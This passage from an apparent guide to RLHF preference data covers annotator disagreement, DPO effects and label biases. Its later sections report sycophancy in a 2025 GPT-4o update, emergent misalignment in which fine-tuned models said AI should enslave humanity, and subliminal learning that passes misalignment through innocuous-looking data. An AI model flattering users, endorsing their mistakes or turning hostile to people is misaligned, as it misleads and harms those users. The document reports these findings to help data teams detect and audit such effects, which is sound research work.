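An AUROC of 0.65 is still low, since the model would rank the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time. A team with several labels per pair doesn't need a prediction, because it can look at the votes. The method is more useful for finding which prompts in an unlabelled pool deserve extra annotators.

### What to do with a contested pair

Suppose five annotators judge the necklace answers, and three prefer the short one. The developer has at least six options.

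| Choice | What the model learns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Nothing from this pair | The people who labelled the remaining pairs |
| Take the majority | The short answer is better, as if all five had agreed | The three who preferred it |
| Keep every label | The short answer has a 60% chance of winning a comparison | All five annotators |
| Learn a distribution | The short answer is slightly ahead, but people differ widely | The developer, who still has to choose how the policy should respond |
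| Keep groups separate | One model favours short answers and another favours long ones | The developer, who defines the groups, and then each group |
| Apply a written rule | Whichever answer fits the rule is better | The author of the rule |

Dropping contested pairs is simple, but it would have shrunk MultiPref by 39%. It would also remove many of the pairs about refusals, so the model would get less guidance on when and how to refuse.

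Majority voting keeps the pair but discards the size of the majority. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO then treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. They propose giving contested pairs less weight, though an evenly split pair still keeps half the maximum weight. They also estimate each annotator's reliability and trust the more reliable ones more. This should help with careless labels, but it assumes that each pair has a true preference. Someone who consistently likes long answers in a group that likes short ones could look unreliable.

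Keeping every label preserves the 60–40 split, at least in the training data. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* uses the term soft label for a distribution over labels, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that such labels have improved predictions in several settings. But a model trained with DPO won't necessarily write short answers 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. By the formula behind DPO, this multiplies the odds of the short answer over the long one by

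exp(0.4/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of the short answer over the long one rise by a factor of about 58. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model would then write the short one about 58 times as often. A narrow majority among annotators can therefore lead the model to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the developer keeps every vote. Setting β to 1 would preserve the 60–40 split in this example, but would also weaken the effect of every other label.

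Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these approaches in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and the table shows the average change from the models' scores before DPO.

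| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but keeping every rating also provides about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer. People disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set must have been very small. Comparing averages with majorities is fairer because both give at most one rating per answer, and averages still did clearly better. However, lower toxicity doesn't show that a model better serves the people who were outvoted.

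*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses that problem more directly by grouping annotators according to how often they agree and modelling each group's labels separately. This predicted labels better than either majority voting or modelling every annotator separately, but the experiments covered subjective classification tasks, not chatbots. With 500 preference pairs, each group could have too few labels to train its own model.

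A written rule gives the clearest training signal. For example, if the rule requires a short answer to any question of taste unless the user asks for detail, an adjudicator can label the necklace pair consistently with similar ones. For ambiguous requests, the best rule may be to ask what the user meant or to cover both meanings. If neither candidate answer does this, labeling them won't teach the model to do it, so someone has to write a better answer.

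### How much the choice of annotators matters

Ali and colleagues also trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different demographic groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

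These effects are real but fairly small. Training on women's ratings instead of men's changed toxicity by about a seventh as much as training on everyone's ratings did. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so a person's demographic group is a poor guide to their preferences.

Professional background may matter too. Two of the four annotators on each MultiPref pair were experts and the other two were crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

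The 9.2% may be only weak evidence about expertise. If all four annotators came from the same group and each picked the more popular answer 84% of the time, as estimated for InstructGPT's contractors, chance alone would produce opposite winners on about 7% of such pairs. A better test would compare the 9.2% with the rate between two randomly chosen groups of crowdworkers.

Six models came out in the same order whether ranked by the experts' labels or the crowdworkers'. But Jha estimates that with ten models spanning a similar range of quality, at least one would change places 86% of the time. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a team that validates an AI judge against crowdworkers may overestimate how well the judge would match experts.

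PRISM covers a much wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most of them talked with some of 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers gave no guidelines on what counted as a good answer. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy mattered, but their views on whether a model should reflect their values varied widely, with a mean of 54 out of 100.

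In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues let small groups of participants choose their favourite model and measured how well it suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that people liked less. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Groups of 100 White Americans chose models that suited the US population well on average but suited non-White participants less well than the models a representative group chose.

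No single model suited most people. In a simulation where US participants saw the most popular model alongside three random others, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The simulation only selected among existing models, so it doesn't show how much the same people's labels would change a model in training.

PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so it also can't show how people differ on the same pair. Community Alignment is better for this because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

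Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that even a diverse group of annotators may not reveal differences in what people want if the answers they compare are all similar. For example, one grieving person might want encouragement based on their faith, and another might prefer secular advice. If every candidate answer is secular, the labels can't show this difference. When the researchers generated four answers to everyday prompts in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

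Models trained to favour particular values had win rates near 50% with answers generated in the usual way, and roughly 70% to 90% with more varied answers. A GPT-4o judge supplied the labels, so these results show what models can learn from the answers, not what human annotators would teach them. Still, writing more varied answers is a cheap improvement for a small team.

### When a few people set the standard

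Small datasets make these problems worse because a few annotators usually supply all the labels. If three people label 500 pairs, each supplies a third of the labels. MultiPref's annotators each judged about 225 pairs out of 10,000, so no one person's taste could dominate.

Collecting more labels from the same three annotators doesn't make them more representative of users. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers, and a team recruits three annotators at random. There is a 35% chance that most of them prefer long answers, and the model will learn the minority's preference from every relevant pair. With 25 annotators the chance falls to 15%, and with 101 it falls to 2%.

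For questions of taste, 50 people judging ten pairs each would represent users better than one person judging all 500. But 50 people need more training and will interpret the guidelines in more ways. They may also be less suitable for questions that require expertise.

Removing annotators who often disagree with the others can narrow the group further. Before removing anyone, a manager should check whether their choices follow a pattern, such as always preferring cautious medical advice. Careless annotators usually show no pattern beyond simple habits, like always clicking the first answer.

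### The case for one consistent policy

A developer may want the model to follow a written policy rather than reflect a sample of opinion. If annotators disagree about whether a request is dangerous, the model might refuse it in one wording and comply in another. A written policy can make the model's behaviour more predictable, and users can read the policy and object to it. It also solves much of the sampling problem for a small team, because three people can apply a rule consistently even if they don't represent the public.

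*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority of their own, as a representative group whose decisions the developer agrees to accept.

How to treat disagreement depends on the annotators' role. If they are applying the developer's rules, the developer can overrule them, and high agreement is a sign of success. If they represent the public, neither low agreement nor a difference from the developer's own labels shows that anything went wrong. Combining the roles is inconsistent, because annotators can't independently represent the public if the developer removes those who disagree with company policy.

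OpenAI mostly used InstructGPT's contractors in the first role and acknowledged it. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic instead largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

The main objection to a single policy is that its author may have narrow or mistaken views, which consistent labels will spread throughout the dataset. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also warns that developers may try to shift responsibility for a model's behaviour onto annotators while keeping control of the decisions. A developer who writes the rules should say so and not present the result as public opinion.

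The paper recommends separating the different kinds of judgement and choosing a method for each. Experts could decide whether medical advice is correct, the developer could write rules on dangerous requests, and a varied group of users could judge length and tone. The annotation form would then need a separate question for each kind, because a single vote for the "better" answer mixes these judgements.

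A consistent policy also makes automatic evaluation less trustworthy. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. When people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate benchmark, an answer that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five of six cases. A model can therefore score badly for correctly following a policy of refusing risky requests or asking for clarification, so people should check such answers against the written policy.

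## Faults that checking examples one by one does not reveal

When people check a preference pair, they decide whether the label picks the better answer. The label doesn't record why that answer was preferred, but the reason also affects what the model learns. Suppose the cold-water answer to the wool sweater question is also longer and friendlier than the hot-wash answer and uses a numbered list. A reviewer would rightly approve the label, but the pair supports a preference for long, friendly lists as much as a preference for cold water.

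*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) traces this problem to the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice. People know that a student who chose Brown University over Penn State didn't choose alphabetically, but the formula cannot rule that out. In experiments on films and moral dilemmas with about 900 people, the researchers showed participants the reasons a model had inferred from their choices. Letting people correct those reasons could improve the model's predictions of their other choices.

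A model can learn to write longer and friendlier answers if such answers win slightly more often than they lose across the dataset, even when every label is reasonable. If they win and lose equally often, the effects on length and friendliness cancel out.

### Finding what a dataset rewards

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find such patterns without guessing in advance what they might be. They applied it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, a collection of Reddit comments, and votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users compare answers from two models. The method has three steps:

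1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct its input from only a few features. Here it learns 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
2. A GPT-5 model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its values better than chance. About 20 of the 32 features pass on average.
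3. A logistic regression estimates which features annotators favour.

The regression has the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × z + c × ℓ)

where z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the labels. If b is positive, annotators tend to choose the answer with more of the feature, even when the two answers are equally long.

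The first two steps don't use the labels. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between paired answers on which a choice could reveal a preference. The regression finds the expressed preferences, the features that the labels favour or disfavour. If both answers in every laundry pair recommended cold water, the dataset couldn't measure a preference for cold water, however carefully people labelled it.

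PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the differences between answers depend on where the answers come from. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to discuss a subject. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted for diverse values and differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A team can check how its answers differ before it pays for any labels.

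The table shows how the chance of winning changes when an answer has a given feature, after adjusting for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
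| Community Alignment | Suggests concrete steps over a change of mindset | +17 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

A few features explain much of what annotators chose. In the paper's five main datasets, they predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They recovered an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance per dataset, ranging from 93% for LMArena to only 30% for HH-RLHF, so inspecting such features would miss much of what a model learns from HH-RLHF.

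The features also resemble the reasons people give for their choices. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations, and 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being explained, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

LMArena's result on refusals is the most worrying. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one answer had usually refused a harmful or sexual request correctly, while the other had complied. Users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. Each vote is sensible from the user's point of view, since the refusal didn't provide what they had asked for, but a model trained on thousands of these votes learns that refusing is bad.

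The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety part of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 37 percentage points as 37%. Performance on the rest of the test, including maths and following instructions, didn't change significantly. The researchers didn't train an assistant in this experiment.

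In Yeh and Li's experiments, reversing suspicious labels did more harm than removing the pairs. Reversal probably worked here, though, because each pair contained a correct refusal, which a safety policy clearly favoured. Reversing every vote against a refusal could teach a model to refuse harmless requests, so someone should read the pairs first.

A pattern in the data can also be misread. Answers that emphasised sustainability did badly in Community Alignment, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers because they raised sustainability when users had not asked about it. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got information about hosting companies that use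 renewable energy. The annotators were right to reject these answers, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

The method finds correlations, so a feature it identifies may just occur alongside whatever annotators cared about. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

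### Agreement and length

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a supportive reply hasn't made a mistake, so checking that rating on its own would have revealed nothing to correct.

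It is less clear how strongly people prefer agreement in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each answer in three human-labelled datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a separate check, the grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of examples. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

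| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| A valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| A contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| An invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right, which weakens the common claim that people simply reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena's overall figure hides a strong preference for agreeing with users who are in the wrong in a moral or personal matter. Even the harmless part could cause problems if a model learns from it that agreement is good in general.

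A small bias in the labels can also grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that, under light training, agreement with users' mistakes increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Only pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one can create this gap. For the Bradley–Terry model, the bias that matters is the average of

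log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

over such pairs. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every such pair. The reward gap is then log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. By the formula behind DPO, with β at 0.1, the best policy for that reward has its odds of agreeing multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with 10% of users' mistakes before training would agree with about 45% afterwards. Real training may stop well short of this. Still, a reviewer who read 20 of the pairs would expect to see 11 labels one way and 9 the other, which wouldn't look like a bias at all.

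To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

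They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Community Alignment's annotators started their own conversations and showed almost no overall bias, so this can't be the only factor. Still, a small team can easily have people label one another's prompts.

Length is easier to examine because a program can count words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. At 57%, the longer answer would win 285 of 500 pairs. If length made no difference, the longer answer would win at least that often in only about one in 1,000 datasets of this size. Even a small dataset can therefore reveal a length bias this large.

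Some of this preference may be justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a thorough explanation with evidence tends to be longer than a vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. The problem is when a model values length in itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that isolated a single feature, such as jargon, vagueness or extra structure. Reward models and AI judges chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of the tests.

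The paper's remedy is to add pairs in which the padded or flattering answer loses. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can cause training to reinforce related ones instead, so a team that penalises length might get answers with more bullet points or more flattery. The team should measure all the patterns again after correcting one.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used a more exact version of the influence calculation described earlier to find the labels behind a bias. Their validation sets contained only the behaviour they wanted, such as helpful answers without flattery, so training pairs that made the model do worse on those sets were likely to be biased. To test this, they reversed 4% to 7% of the labels in samples of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that longer or more sycophantic answers won. The method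 found those labels better than GPT-4o did, and 171 validation pairs were enough for sycophancy. People also reviewed 100 labels that the method had flagged in the original data and judged 47 to be wrong.

Annotators' working conditions could produce another shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label under prolonged stress may start to prefer different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. If a whole team works under the same strain, its members' judgments could shift in the same direction, and kappa would stay high because they would still agree. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper offers no data on whether it happens.

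### Answers that annotators cannot verify

Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, but less so when the answer is a long program or an expert's chain of reasoning. Suppose an annotator compares the code for two login pages. The first handles passwords safely. The second has clearer comments and passes every test the annotator runs, but it inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a database command, which lets an attacker in. An annotator without security training could easily prefer the second page, even after reading both in full.

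More annotators won't help if most of them make the same mistake. If each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing the safe version, a majority of three chooses it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. The votes would look like those on a pair where 60% of people correctly preferred the winner. Neither kappa nor the feature analysis would reveal the problem.

Min and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which people struggled to judge summaries of long passages because they couldn't review the whole source. A common response is to have a capable model help, for instance by pointing out possible errors. They caution that this can fail too, and that nobody knows whether it will keep working as tasks get harder. An annotator who can't check a piece of code can't really check a model's criticism of it either, and may copy the model's opinion, in which case the feedback comes from the AI.

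A team can measure whether a model's help misleads annotators by mixing in pairs whose right answer it already knows, because the code fails a hidden test or an expert has found the flaw. If annotators get 45 out of 50 right without help and 48 with it, the help is probably harmless. The team should also include pairs where the model's advice is wrong, to see whether annotators follow it blindly.

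Experts can check a sample and use it to correct the other annotators. In a simulation based on HelpSteer2 ratings, Min and colleagues used a simulated expert's labels to work out how a non-expert should reweight different qualities, which brought the non-expert's judgements closer to the expert's. Real annotators may find it harder to change how they judge. For code, running a good set of tests is often cheaper than either approach. The annotation form should also offer "I could not verify this", so that annotators don't record guesses as judgements.

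### Data that looks harmless or teaches more than its subject

Undetected flaws in training code can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects other than coding, an effect first reported in 2025 and known as emergent misalignment. According to a Japanese summary from Nature Asia, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers, some saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before the training.

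A security expert who read that training data would have rejected it, so the experiment isn't an argument against reading the examples. But the expert would probably have expected the model to write bad code, not to become hostile to people. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies from question to question, so a short test on a few subjects could easily miss it.

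Subliminal learning, also first described in 2025, can occur even when the text contains nothing a checker would reject. Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned, even though nobody could have found the problem by reading them.

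The effect has limits that make it less alarming for most hand-checked datasets. According to Cloud and colleagues, it occurs only when both models share the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models and found that the effect occurred with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, but disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It was also sensitive to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, 50% of a model's answers named wolves under the system prompt used in training, but only 13% did without a system prompt. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods aren't public, so it is unclear how far these limits extend.

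Preference data can carry hidden effects between different models as well. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 pairs from an existing collection of 740,000 to make a model more sycophantic or misaligned. Training on these pairs with DPO increased the chosen trait more than training on a random selection did, even though no new answers were written. This result seems more relevant to human labelling than the number sequences do, because a team that keeps only some of its pairs is also making a selection, though normally without any such aim.

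Methods for detecting these effects are starting to appear. The same paper describes one that recovers a written description of the hidden trait from the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports another that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the model's task performance, but the paper tested only preferences for particular animals. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

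A team can lower the risk by recording which model wrote each answer, along with any system prompt or earlier fine-tuning. Answers from an altered copy of the model the team plans to train deserve the most suspicion.

### An audit after labelling

Once the labels are final, the team should look at the dataset as a whole. It can start with a spreadsheet that records, for every pair, which answer is longer, which uses more formatting, which refuses, which expresses more doubt and which agrees more with the user. A language model can fill in most of these columns, provided a person checks a sample. The team then calculates how often the longer answer was preferred, and does the same for the other features. With several thousand pairs, it can also use the method from *What's In My Human Feedback?* to look for features it hadn't thought of.

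With 500 pairs, only large patterns are visible. If the two answers differ on a feature in 15% of pairs, the win rate for that feature is calculated from 75 pairs and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 5,000 pairs, the margin falls to about 4 points. Testing 32 features at the usual 5% level will also produce one or two false alarms on average. So before changing anything, someone should read 20 or so of the pairs behind each pattern and decide whether the guidelines support it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest also dividing the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid, since a preference for agreement is a fault only in some of them.

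To test coverage, the team lists the situations in which people will use the model and counts the pairs for each. If 1% of requests are about medicines, a random set of 500 pairs will contain about five of them, too few to teach a careful policy. The shortage of agentic tool use in Claude 4's safety data was a gap of this kind. The team should also count the pairs whose answers differ in the behavior being taught. Fifty pairs about medicines won't teach a model to recommend seeing a doctor if, in each pair, both answers recommend it or neither does.

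Training on subsets can show where a behaviour comes from. The team first trains several models on random selections of about 80% of the pairs to see how much the results vary by chance. It then leaves out one annotator, topic or source of answers at a time. If removing one person's labels changes the model's tone far more than removing the same number at random, the team should recheck those labels. Fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs takes little enough compute to repeat many times. When the cause isn't obvious, influence calculations with a small validation set can narrow the search to individual pairs.

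The most important test is how the trained model behaves on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. It can reveal some biases that are too small to find in the labels. Telling a 55% preference for agreement from an even split takes about 400 pairs in which one answer agrees with a mistake and the other corrects it, and a dataset of 500 pairs might contain only 20 of these. But if training raised agreement with mistakes from 10% to 45%, as in the earlier calculation, 100 test questions containing a mistake would make the increase obvious.

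The starting model should answer the same questions for comparison. If training has made the model misbehave in 1% of its answers, a reader needs to check about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which takes five hours at a minute each. The questions should cover many unrelated subjects because emergent misalignment is so uneven across them. The tests should also include the system prompt, tools and any personal information about the user that the real product will supply. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

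Testers should be able to report problems that no metric covers. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it.
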